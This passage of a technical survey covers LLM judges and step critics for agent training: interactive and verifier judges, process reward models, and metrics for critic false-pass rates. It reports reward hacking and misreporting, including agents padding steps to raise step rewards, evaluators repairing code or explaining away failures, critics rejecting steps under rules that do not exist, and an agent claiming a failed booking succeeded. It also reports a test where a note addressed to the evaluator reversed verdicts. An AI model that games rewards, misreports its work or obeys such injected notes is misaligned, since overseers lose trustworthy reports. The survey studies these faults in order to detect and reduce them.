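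Long code is less likely to raise this judge's score because code affects the recording only if it changes what the page does. If the menu fails to open after a click, the frames show no menu, however many lines the agent wrote for it. A confident claim that every button works doesn't change the frames either. The protection is incomplete because the judge also reads the source code. But when the Qwen Team used each judge as a training reward, the model trained with the interactive judge reached higher test scores, and its output length stayed stable.

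The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts as training examples. Fine-tuning on these examples raised an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus from 78 to 84 on an internal, human-graded benchmark. The team reports no results for examples chosen at random or by the static judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the interactive judge.

The planner writes its whole list in advance because deciding each action separately would cost more and let errors build up. The judge therefore can't adapt if an unexpected window covers the page partway through. The remaining actions may miss their targets, and a good page may fail. The team also concedes that neither static nor interactive judges capture qualities such as natural animation and visual polish, which people notice at a glance.

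### Testing a repository that the agent wrote from scratch

A judge has more to check when an agent builds an entire software project from a written specification. The specification leaves the internal design open, and a thorough test suite could need hundreds of cases. The Qwen Team therefore used another agent as the evaluator. The evaluator breaks the specification into a checklist, examines and runs the code, and returns an overall score and the share of items that pass.

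The team compared the evaluator's scores with results from existing test suites for 104 tasks, using up to four attempts at each. Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running anything and passed programs that only looked right. When they did run tests, they checked individual functions and missed that the whole project wouldn't start. Sometimes they repaired the agent's code before grading it, ran the agent's own tests instead of writing new ones, or explained away a failure as acceptable behaviour.

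The team revised the instructions to prevent each fault. Between the first and fourth revisions, the share of tasks for which the evaluator picked the best attempt rose from 57.9 to 67.4 per cent. A fifth revision with long lists of prohibited commands reduced it to 59.6 per cent, apparently because the model couldn't follow so many rules at once. The average loss from wrong picks hardly changed, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the first revision and 0.089 after the fourth, because the evaluator made fewer mistakes but the remaining ones caused larger losses.

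How much a better evaluator helps also depends on what it is used for. With the fourth set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best attempt in 70.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 54.5 per cent, but they were almost equal as filters. The attempts that Opus rated 8 or higher, which the instructions define as passing, had an average test score of 0.615 out of 1, compared with 0.611 for those that DeepSeek passed. Both accepted a lot of code that failed many tests. Reinforcement learning, unlike filtering, needs a reliable ranking and scores that differ between attempts.

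Filtering the training data with the evaluator helped slightly. A smaller Qwen model scored 23.52 after fine-tuning on 9,139 attempts that the evaluator had approved, compared with 21.61 after fine-tuning on a random sample of the same size and 11.41 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on all 19,050 attempts without the evaluator gave a score of 24.75, so a developer with enough computing power could skip the filter.

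### Checking a solution forwards and backwards

A judge that reads a plausible argument from beginning to end tends to accept its errors. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a counting problem in which the solution gave the number of ways to choose 3 items from 34 as 5,884. An ordinary judge repeated the figure and accepted the solution. The paper's Agentic Verifier calculated the number in Python, got 5,984 and rejected the solution.

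The verifier makes two passes over each solution. The forward pass starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from what came before. The backward pass starts from the final answer, determines what must be true for it to hold, and checks whether the solution establishes this. The backward pass is meant to catch arguments that read well but ignore a condition of the problem. In each pass, the model plans its checks, carries them out with up to three Python calls, and gives a verdict of true or false.

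To choose among candidate solutions, Zhang and colleagues average the verifier's confidence in "true" over both passes. To decide whether a solution needs revision, they accept it only if the verifier judges it correct in both passes. If the verifier finds an error in either pass, it writes suggestions for the model that wrote the solution.

A single model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, performs both passes. It was trained first on about 15,000 synthetic checks that had reached the right verdict, then by reinforcement learning on 50,000 more examples, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When it chose among 128 candidate solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems, 79.0 per cent of its choices were correct, against 72.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B without this training or procedure. Python accounts for little of the gain. With 32 candidates,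 the verifier scored 73.2 per cent without Python and 73.8 per cent with it.

The trained verifier's feedback also helped a weaker model revise its work. The weaker model solved about 37 per cent of problems from the Chinese university entrance exam alone, 64.9 per cent after one round of feedback from the original Qwen3-4B and 75.6 per cent after one round from the trained verifier. Further rounds brought almost no improvement.

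These tests cover mathematics, programming problems and factual questions, where the judge is given the whole problem. To judge an agent's trajectory, it may also need outside information. For example, the judge can use Python to check the price difference between two flights, but it would need access to the airline's database to find out whether the agent booked either of them.

### What more careful checking costs

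Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of their verifier on a single A100 graphics processor that handled 128 solutions at a time:

| Judge | Tokens per solution | Rounds | Python calls | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one reading | 2,560 | 1.0 | 0 | 119.0 |
| Forward pass only | 4,114 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 159.1 |
| Backward pass only | 4,235 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 164.3 |
| Both passes | 8,349 | 11.3 | 1.6 | 323.4 |

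The full check uses about 3.3 times as many tokens as a single reading and takes 2.7 times as long. For a training run with 1,000 tasks and eight attempts at each, it takes about 5.6 hours of processor time instead of 2.1. Either pass alone needs about half as much computation as both and still gives competitive results.

A rubric judge like the one in *AdvancedIF* needs no browser or code execution, so most of its expense comes earlier, when experts write rubrics and label responses. Judges that run the agent's work also need a browser or a container for every attempt, and they can fail for technical reasons. For example, some runs of the Qwen Team's repository evaluator ended without a readable report. In reinforcement learning, a failed evaluation leaves the attempt without a reward, so the developer has to either repeat the evaluation or drop the attempt.

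## Critics that score single steps

When an attempt fails after fifty actions, an outcome reward counts against all of them equally. A step-level critic, often called a process reward model, scores each action separately. To build one, a developer needs a definition of a good step and an affordable way to measure it.

### The value of a step

A step in a mathematical proof is usually either right or wrong, but actions in an environment are harder to classify. A web agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button and lose very little. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, therefore define the value of an action by what follows it. For a task that ends in success or failure, the value is the probability that the agent eventually succeeds if it takes action $a_t$ after the history $s_t$ and then carries on as usual:

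$$Q(s_t, a_t) = P(\text{success} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The direct way to estimate this is to return to the point just after the action, let the agent finish the task several times and count the successes. In the rebooking case, suppose 12 of 16 continuations succeed after the agent looks up the fare. The estimated value is then 0.75. If only one of 16 succeeds after the agent cancels the wrong ticket, the estimate drops to about 0.06, so the cancellation is the harmful step.

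Sixteen continuations are enough to detect a disastrous step but not a small improvement. An estimate of 0.75 from 16 continuations has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/16), or about 0.11. To distinguish a value of 0.75 from one of 0.70 with reasonable confidence, the developer would need over 600 continuations from each point. Even with 16, scoring every step of a fifty-action attempt takes about 19,600 extra actions if each continuation brings the total to fifty actions. That is almost 400 times as many as the attempt itself took.

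The method also requires an environment that the developer can reset to any point. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is often impossible for agents, which cannot, for example, unsend an email and try again.

### Promise and progress

AgentPRM is a critic that learns to predict step values from complete attempts, without branching off continuations. Xi and colleagues call the value itself promise. They call the change from one step to the next progress:

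$$\text{progress}_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

If the rebooking had a value of 0.60 before the fare lookup, the lookup's progress is +0.15 and that of the wrong cancellation is about −0.69. The critic's training loss adds its squared errors on the two quantities:

$$L = L_{\text{promise}} + \beta L_{\text{progress}}$$

The experiments use β = 1. The second term makes the critic more sensitive to changes between neighbouring steps. It matters only because real predictions are imperfect, since a critic that predicted every value perfectly would also get the differences right.

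The training labels come from 16 ordinary attempts at each task. Each step's label combines the final result with the critic's current predictions for later steps, a technique called temporal-difference learning.

Xi and colleagues then used the critic to guide a search. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, the critic scores them, and the search continues only from the most promising partial attempts. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's scores on a simulated shop, a grid world and a crafting game, using the widest search they tried.

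| Critic that guides the search | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model fine-tuned on its own successes) | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Outcome critic | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Labelling by repeated continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and led to a lower score, 70.5. But that version labelled a step 1 if any of its 16 continuations succeeded. A step with only a 10 per cent chance of success would get this label about 81 per cent of the time, so averaging the 16 results might have narrowed the gap. The tasks are short, with at most 6 rounds in WebShop and 20 in the other two. The search also needs an environment that can branch.

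### A score from two versions of the agent

Oh and colleagues avoid training a step critic altogether. They compare an agent that has been through reinforcement learning with a reference model from before that training. Because training raises the probability of actions that lead to reward, an action that the trained model favours much more than the reference did is probably useful. Their score, the progress advantage, is

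$$A(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

where β is a positive constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose training raised the probability of asking for the passenger's consent from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered that of cancelling immediately from 0.4 to 0.1. With β = 1, asking scores +1.1 and cancelling −1.4.

Oh and colleagues prove that this ratio equals the action's advantage over the average action in the same state, even when user replies and tool outputs are random. The proof assumes that the trained model is optimal for its training objective, which they concede is hard to check for released models. The score also reflects whatever the training rewarded, including anything it rewarded by mistake.

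Using the score to choose among eight attempts by Qwen3.5-9B raised the average success rate over four benchmarks from 54.7 per cent for all attempts to 62.1 per cent for the chosen ones. Compared with a single attempt made without random sampling, the chosen attempts did better on WebShop (42 against 21 per cent) and the τ²-bench airline tasks (72 against 60), but not on the other two benchmarks.

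The results also depend on how token scores are combined. Oh and colleagues picked the best method for each task, though they report that one fixed method still beat the alternatives. For three of the four agents, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was better at predicting which retail conversations would succeed.

### Judging actions before they happen

A judge can also score proposed actions directly. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate websites through screenshots, clicks and typing. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites. Training then samples several new candidate actions for each recorded screen. The judge is given the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed target marked, and it accepts or rejects each candidate.

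The optimiser compares candidate actions for the same screen, so it assigns credit to a single action. None of the candidates runs on the live site, which avoids slow browser runs, but the judge must then predict what each action would do.

PRO-CUA raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark from 27.5 to 42.4 per cent. A version that rewarded only actions matching those in successful attempts reached 34.7 per cent. When He and colleagues restricted the judge to the same successful attempts, the agent reached 36.6 or 36.8 per cent, depending on the judge. Most of PRO-CUA's lead therefore seems to come from also learning from failed attempts, where there is no correct action to copy. On another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the matching rule did slightly better, at 29.9 against 28.8 per cent.

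As judges, GPT-5-mini accepted about half of the candidates and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B accepted more than 70 per cent, but the resulting agents were almost equally good. Comparing candidates within a group largely cancels a judge's general leniency, as long as the judge still rates better actions higher.

### Predicting the result of an unfinished attempt

A coding agent may make dozens of tool calls before its patch is ready for testing. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Contextual Early Reward, a method that scores an attempt before it is finished. It evaluates everything the agent has done so far rather than its latest action alone. Ideally the score would be the probability that the attempt will pass the tests, but to choose among attempts at the same task, it only needs to rank them correctly.

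A language model writes a weighted rubric for the task and its current stage, using lessons from earlier attempts whose test results are known. A criterion might be whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing the code. A judge then scores several unfinished attempts against the rubric, and the agent continues only the better ones. With Nemotron 3 Ultra on SWE-bench Verified, this procedure solved 67.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 63.4 per cent for the best method that judged finished attempts, and used about 65 per cent fewer tokens.

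Yao and colleagues also trained Qwen 3.5 9B on attempts that stopped after 40 turns, with the rubric score as the only reward. The model solved 51.6 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 49.7 per cent after training on full attempts with test results, and training used 52.7 per cent fewer tokens. That token count leaves out the earlier attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol needed to write the rubrics. The reported uncertainty leaves out variation between training runs, so the lead of 1.9 points is weak evidence that training on early rubric scores works better than training on test results.

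The early scores agreed with the tests on only 60.9 per cent of pairs of attempts, where guessing would give 50, so it is surprising that they worked at all. One likely reason is that they provide a signal more often than test results do. In the run with test results, 34.3 per cent of groups were useless because every attempt got the same result. The early-reward run discarded only 9.9 per cent.

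### Rewarding advice by its effect

A score shows how well the agent is doing but not what to do next. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) train a critic called Caddie to write advice while the agent works. The training requires neither step labels nor example critiques to imitate.

During training, the agent works on a task until a randomly chosen step. Caddie, the critic, then writes 16 pieces of advice for that point, and the agent finishes the task once with each of them. The reward for each piece of advice is the outcome of the attempt that followed it. Since all 16 attempts continue from the same state, differences between their outcomes reflect the advice and chance. Training updates only Caddie. Afterwards, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

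The table shows success rates with Qwen3-4B as the agent. MuSiQue questions require facts from several passages, which the agent finds either in a supplied set or on Wikipedia. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based simulation.

| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages (%) | MuSiQue, Wikipedia (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
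| Kimi K3, untrained | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Caddie (trained Qwen3-4B) | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

The trained critic gave more useful advice than Kimi K3, a much stronger model. Polezhaev and colleagues also trained the agent itself on MuSiQue until it stopped improving. A newly trained critic then raised the agent's success rate from 49.7 to 63.6 per cent.

The critic trained on MuSiQue's Wikipedia searches also helped with customer service, though less. With the larger Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, it raised success from 50.3 to 58.1 per cent on retail tasks and from 74.4 to 78.1 per cent on airline tasks. There were only 20 airline tasks, each repeated eight times. Bad advice can lower success considerably. On the same airline tasks, advice from untrained Kimi K3 lowered it to 62.5 per cent, and advice from Agent-RRM, the judge with written critiques described earlier, lowered it to 49.4 per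 cent.

Caddie still needs continuations and an environment that can return to the same state, but only during training. It also suits only tasks that require further interaction, because on a self-contained mathematics problem the critic could earn its reward by solving the problem and telling the agent what to write.

### How well models recognise a bad step

Benchmarks for judges often grade only whole attempts. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 attempts at search, tool-use and customer-service tasks. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After a mistake, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects it. Two experts labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps.

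| Model used as critic | Steps labelled correctly (%) | First error found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5 | 52.0 |

The second column also counts an attempt as correct if neither the critic nor the experts found an error. A critic that labelled every step +1 would be right about 60 per cent of the time, by a rough calculation from the benchmark's statistics, and several smaller models scored below that. Finding the first error is harder, but it is necessary if training is to penalise the cause instead of the consequences. In the longest quarter of attempts, accuracy on this measure fell by 11 to 22 points.

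The models are biased towards approval. They have most trouble with neutral steps and often label them as correct, partly because it may not be clear until later whether a search was useful. Five types of error recur. Critics miss small factual mistakes or policy violations in long texts, flaws in reasoning such as repeating a failed action, and faulty tool calls. They also reject correct steps for breaking rules that do not exist, and they confuse useful exploration with wasted effort.

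Even imperfect step labels can help a critic choose among attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning picked a correct answer to 56.6 per cent of GAIA questions when it judged only outcomes, and to 64.2 per cent when it also used step labels. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the gain is about four answers.

### Looking busy

The main objection to step rewards is that an agent can learn to produce steps that score well without finishing the task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports an example in video editing. The step judge rewarded habits such as inspecting the video and reflecting on the work. After 30 updates, the step reward was still rising while the outcome reward fell, possibly because the agent used too many of its limited turns on these habits.

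The way step scores are combined can create further loopholes. According to *ScalePRM* (2025), mathematics models rewarded partly for their average step score split simple operations into many trivial steps. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into one step. An average can also favour agents that give up. In AgentProcessBench, the weakest agent had a relatively high share of correct steps because it often stopped early on hard tasks.

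One reply is to reward progress instead of activity. If each step earns the change in some measure $\Phi$ of how good the current state is, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

An agent that opens a useful page and then leaves it gains 0.1 and loses 0.1. If $\Phi$ is fixed and equals zero at the end of every attempt, all attempts from the same start get the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which behaviour is best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) extends this guarantee to step critics in general, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, a judge that gives one point for every sensible action rewards ten such actions more than five.

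Other remedies limit the reward an agent can get from steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) adds rule-based checks that can only subtract reward, for instance when an agent reruns the same test command to appear to be repairing something. These checks cover only the tricks their designers anticipated. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes a method for code generation that makes the step reward conditional on running the code. In the video-editing study, reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely removed the harm, but the final score of 0.568 was close to the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone.

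Step critics can also become outdated when the agent changes, because a step's value depends on which agent continues from it. On web research tasks, Caddie's advice to search further helped the small agent most, while its advice to stop and answer helped the larger one most. Yao and colleagues found a similar problem when they swapped the lessons behind their rubrics between two agents. Lessons from the stronger Qwen 3.6 27B raised Nemotron's score by one or two points, while Nemotron's lessons lowered Qwen's by five to seven.

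PRO-CUA addresses part of this problem by collecting new screens from the current agent in every round, so the judge scores situations that the agent reaches. Other methods update the critic or its rubrics alongside the agent. Both add work to training, and neither prevents an agent from learning to exploit a mistake that the critic keeps making.

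## Measuring how often a critic is wrong

A developer can measure how often a critic is wrong by comparing its verdicts with more reliable labels, usually from people. The choice of trajectories and error measure matters a lot, because a critic may agree with people most of the time even though most of the work it accepts has failed.

### Labelling the agent's own attempts

The developer first collects trajectories from the agent that the critic will evaluate, on the tasks the agent will face. The sample must include many failures, since only failed trajectories can reveal false passes. Where possible, these should be the agent's own failures, because agents fail in different ways. A weak agent may stop halfway or call tools that don't exist, while a stronger one may get nineteen steps right and the twentieth wrong.

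People then label each facet of a trajectory separately. For the rebooking, the facets are the booking, the passenger's consent, the final message and any side effects. The labelers need to see the final database as well as the conversation, or a confident message may mislead them as it misleads the critic. At least two people should label each trajectory independently, because frequent disagreement means the question is unclear or the evidence is incomplete.

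The critic evaluates the same trajectories, and the developer calculates three rates for each facet: precision (the share of accepted attempts that are successes), recall (the share of successes the critic accepts) and the false-pass rate (the share of failures the critic accepts).

The developer has to repeat the procedure when the agent changes, because training alters both how often the agent succeeds and how it fails. Changing the critic's model or prompt also requires new measurements, but the developer can reuse the old labels.

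### Why plain agreement is misleading

Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, on tasks so hard that only 10 per cent of attempts succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 succeed and the judge accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 270 of the 900 failures. If a developer used this judge to filter training data, only 90 of the 360 accepted attempts, or 25 per cent, would be successes.

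If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-pass rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

On tasks where half the attempts succeed, the same judge has a precision of 75 per cent. Precision measured on a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to harder tasks. To reach a precision of 90 per cent when only 10 per cent of attempts succeed, a judge with this recall could accept no more than about 1.1 per cent of failed attempts.

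The overall rate of agreement with the labels does not reveal the problem. The judge is right about 90 successes and 630 failures, so it agrees with the labels 72 per cent of the time. A judge that rejected everything would agree 90 per cent of the time, but it would be useless because it would never identify a success.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the recall and the share of failures that the judge rejects. It gives the example judge 80 per cent and the judge that rejects everything 50 per cent, whatever the mix of tasks. Another common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same acceptance rates would reach by chance:

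$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The example judge accepts 36 per cent of attempts, so $p_e$ is 0.36 × 0.10 + 0.64 × 0.90 = 0.612 and kappa is about 0.28. For the judge that rejects everything, kappa is 0. Both measures still combine false passes and false fails in one number, so a developer should also look at the false-pass and false-fail rates separately.

### Judges of web agents

AgentRewardBench (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of how well judges evaluate agents that operate websites. It contains 1,302 trajectories from five web benchmarks. Experts labelled whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused unintended side effects and whether it repeated actions unnecessarily.

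*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer judges against the labels of 292 of these trajectories. Each judge received the goal, the list of steps and a shortened text version of the final page, but no screenshots. The table also includes Kev-4B, a small decision model, meaning that it returns a probability for each question without writing any text. The published precision and recall imply 92 successes and 200 failures, and the false-pass rates and agreement below are derived from those counts.

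| Judge | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | False-pass rate (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 34.8 | 88.9 | 2.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 63.0 | 77.3 | 8.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 65.2 | 81.1 | 7.0 | 84.2 |
| Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 54.3 | 89.3 | 3.0 | 83.6 |
| Kev-4B | 88.0 | 65.3 | 21.5 | 81.5 |

Kev-4B agrees with the experts more often than Haiku 5.5 does, but it accepts over ten times as many failures. The four language models are much stricter than the judge in the example above and miss between a third and two-thirds of the successes. Their precision would still fall on harder tasks. If only 10 per cent of attempts succeeded and the other rates stayed the same, precision would be about 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and about 67 per cent for Opus 5.5.

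Some of the difference between judges comes only from the threshold at which they accept an attempt. The figures for Kev-4B assume that it accepts an attempt when it estimates the probability of success to be at least 0.5. When Subramanian raised this threshold until precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, recall fell from 88.0 to 29.3 per cent. The probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure doesn't depend on the threshold. It was 0.887 for Kev-4B, 0.918 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.933 for Opus 5.5.

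Each facet needs its own measurement, as the other two show. The language models recognised repeated actions well, with F1 scores of 84 to 90 per cent, but scored only 27 to 34 per cent on side effects. One likely reason is that repetition is visible in the list of steps, while a side effect may leave no trace on the final page. The side-effect scores are also rough, because only 19 trajectories had side effects. A judge that never reported a side effect would still agree with the experts more than 90 per cent of the time, and Kev-4B reported none at the 0.5 threshold.

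### Judges of phone agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 attempts by four agents at tasks in 68 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the attempts as successes or failures, two to four students per attempt, and then discussed their disagreements. Before discussion, pairs agreed 88.4 per cent of the time. The labels are nearly balanced, with 492 successes and 439 failures, so plain agreement is less misleading here than on the web tasks.

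The researchers combined six judging methods with five language models. Agreement with the students ranged from 76.4 to 90.9 per cent. The highest figure came from a simple method that gives the model the task, the agent's actions and 48 screenshots spread over the attempt. More elaborate methods were not consistently better, and adding screenshots did not always help. At about equal cost, GPT-5-mini reached 91.2 per cent with 16 fairly sharp images and 86.6 per cent with 192 very small ones.

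Judges with similar agreement can make opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined the attempts that at least four of the five methods from earlier benchmarks had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such attempts, and 30 were false fails. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were false passes. GPT-5-mini often relied on the last screenshot and missed evidence that the agent had finished the task earlier. Qwen tended to overlook a condition, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or to accept a half-finished task. Both models also accepted screens that only resembled the right result.

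The most useful measure depends on what the judge is for. F1 was the best guide to how accurately a judge ranks agents. Across the 30 combinations of method and model, F1 had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy, while precision had no correlation with it. A judge can achieve high precision by accepting only the clearest successes, which could distort the ranking if some agents' successes look clearer than others'. The 30 judges share methods and models, so their results are not independent. In a smaller experiment that used judges as training rewards, higher agreement generally went with better agents.

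The students' labels can also be used to check programs. On attempts from the AndroidWorld benchmark, the built-in rule-based checker agreed with the students 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 92.2 per cent for the simple method with GPT-5-mini.

### Choosing the better of two trajectories

Group-relative training and best-of-several selection depend on how a critic ranks attempts at the same task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, test how well critics do this with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. The trajectories in each pair share a task and tools, and the critic has to choose the better one. The tasks involve refusing harmful requests, coping with irrelevant or missing tools, planning, and recovering from errors. About 70 per cent of the trajectories come from ordinary runs, and the rest contain deliberate changes.

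Most of the labels come from language models. Three models scored each trajectory, the researchers discarded cases that remained ambiguous after a review, and a further model check had to confirm which trajectory was better. Two people then compared the trajectories in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other was high, with kappa ranging from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals, but these figures don't measure how well they agreed with the models' labels.

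Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged only 69.96 per cent. The average conceals large differences between kinds of task:

| Judge | Refusing harmful requests (%) | Hard planning over several turns (%) | Average of all seven categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 55.9 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 75.0 | 61.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.8 | 45.8 | 68.5 |

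The first two categories in the table have only 51 and 73 pairs, so small differences are unreliable, but the contrast between Qwen-Plus and GPT-5 is too large to dismiss. Accuracy fell sharply as trajectories got longer, and several judges did worse than chance above 32,000 tokens. A judge that compares two trajectories has to read both at once, which probably contributed to the decline.

Wang and colleagues found that judges made several recurring mistakes. The judges preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. They gave credit for a retry even when the agent had repeated the failed call unchanged. When a user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often rewarded an agent that completed the original plan.

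This kind of comparison can't measure a false-pass rate, because the judge has to choose a trajectory even if both failed. It is useful for evaluating a critic that ranks attempts, but much less useful for evaluating a filter that decides which ones to keep.

The scoring scale can matter as much as the choice of judge. In another of Subramanian's experiments, judges scored 16 answers to each question, and the highest-scoring answer counted as their choice. Opus 5.5 chose a correct answer for 67.3 per cent of questions on a scale from 1 to 6, and for 90.7 per cent on a scale from 1 to 100. On the 1-to-6 scale, about ten answers tied for the top score on average. A developer should therefore validate a critic with the same scale and instructions that it will use in training.

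### Testing a critic with planted faults

Human labels are expensive, and even a large sample may contain few examples of a rare fault. Another approach is to damage a correct trajectory in a known way, so that the change itself determines the label. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes nine such changes. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the rebooking.

| Change to the trajectory | Example |
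|---|---|
| Alter an argument | The cancellation call has the wrong reservation number |
| Swap one tool for another | The agent calls the cancellation tool instead of looking up the fare |
| Insert an invented tool | The agent calls a refund tool that the airline doesn't have |
| Remove a required argument | The booking call has no flight number |
| Add a meaningless argument | The fare lookup includes a made-up field |
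| Delete an intermediate step | The agent never checks the time of purchase |
| Alter a tool's result | The database returns a different price |
| Cut the trajectory in half | The record ends before the new booking |
| Add redundant steps | The agent looks up the same fare three times |

The judge compares the correct and damaged versions side by side, once in each order. If its choice depends on the order, it is responding partly to position. The last change tests whether the judge prefers a longer trajectory for its length alone.

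KC reports results only for ordinary text, not for agent trajectories. Its experiment used a single judge with 7 billion parameters and ten reference texts per language. In English, the judge preferred the undamaged text 81.5 per cent of the time, but for only 63 per cent of pairs did it reach the same verdict when the order of the two texts was swapped. The sample is small, but it illustrates why accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge's verdicts are stable.

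Planted faults are most useful for facets such as side effects, where a developer can create hundreds of cases instead of waiting for 19 to occur naturally. They measure whether a critic notices a particular fault, but not how often the critic is wrong about the agent's real failures, because the developer chooses which faults to plant and how many of each. The developer may also leave out the fault that matters most. For example, none of the nine changes moves the cancellation before the passenger's consent.

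Artificial faults can be easier to detect than real ones. If a developer changes the reservation number in a tool call but leaves the reply unchanged, a critic may detect the mismatch without understanding the task. When a real agent enters the wrong number, the database returns the record for that number, so the call and the reply match. An altered trajectory can also be wrongly labeled as faulty, for instance when the deleted step was unnecessary. If the critic evaluates one trajectory at a time, the developer must also include unaltered ones, since a critic that rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

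A related test checks whether text addressed to the critic can change its verdict. Subramanian added a note to the evaluator to the worse of two answers. The note reversed less than 5 per cent of previously correct verdicts for five of the 14 decision models tested, and 17 to 49 per cent for the other nine. The most vulnerable model, Mercury-Decide, was the third most accurate on ordinary comparisons, so a critic that judges honest answers well can still be easy to manipulate. The test used written answers, and a full trajectory gives an agent many more places to put such text.

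### Rewriting a rubric to reduce false passes

A developer who has labelled trajectories can also use them to improve the judge. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) do this without changing the judge's weights. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a general rubric and has the judge apply it to trajectories with known outcomes. A language model then reads the cases the judge got wrong and rewrites the rubric to describe evidence that would have led to the right verdict. The method keeps a new rubric only if the judge's verdicts match the outcomes of separate validation trajectories at least as often as they did with the best rubric so far.

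On τ-bench, this produced a rubric with five criteria, including whether the agent fulfilled the request and whether its tool calls ran without errors. The researchers tested it on 62 new trajectories, of which 10 were successes and 52 were failures:

| Judge | Successes accepted (of 10) | Failures accepted (of 52) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 2 | 9 | 72.6 |
| General rubric with four labelled examples | 3 | 17 | 61.3 |
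| Rewritten rubric | 2 | 6 | 77.4 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 83.9 |

The false-pass rate fell from 17.3 to 11.5 per cent, or from nine false passes to six. This is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many false passes. In one of the three cases that changed, the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking was successful. The judge accepted this attempt when using the general rubric and rejected it when using the rewritten one.

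Three cases are too few to establish that the rewritten rubric is better. If the two rubrics were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. On a second benchmark, WebShop, the rewritten rubric reduced false passes only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures.

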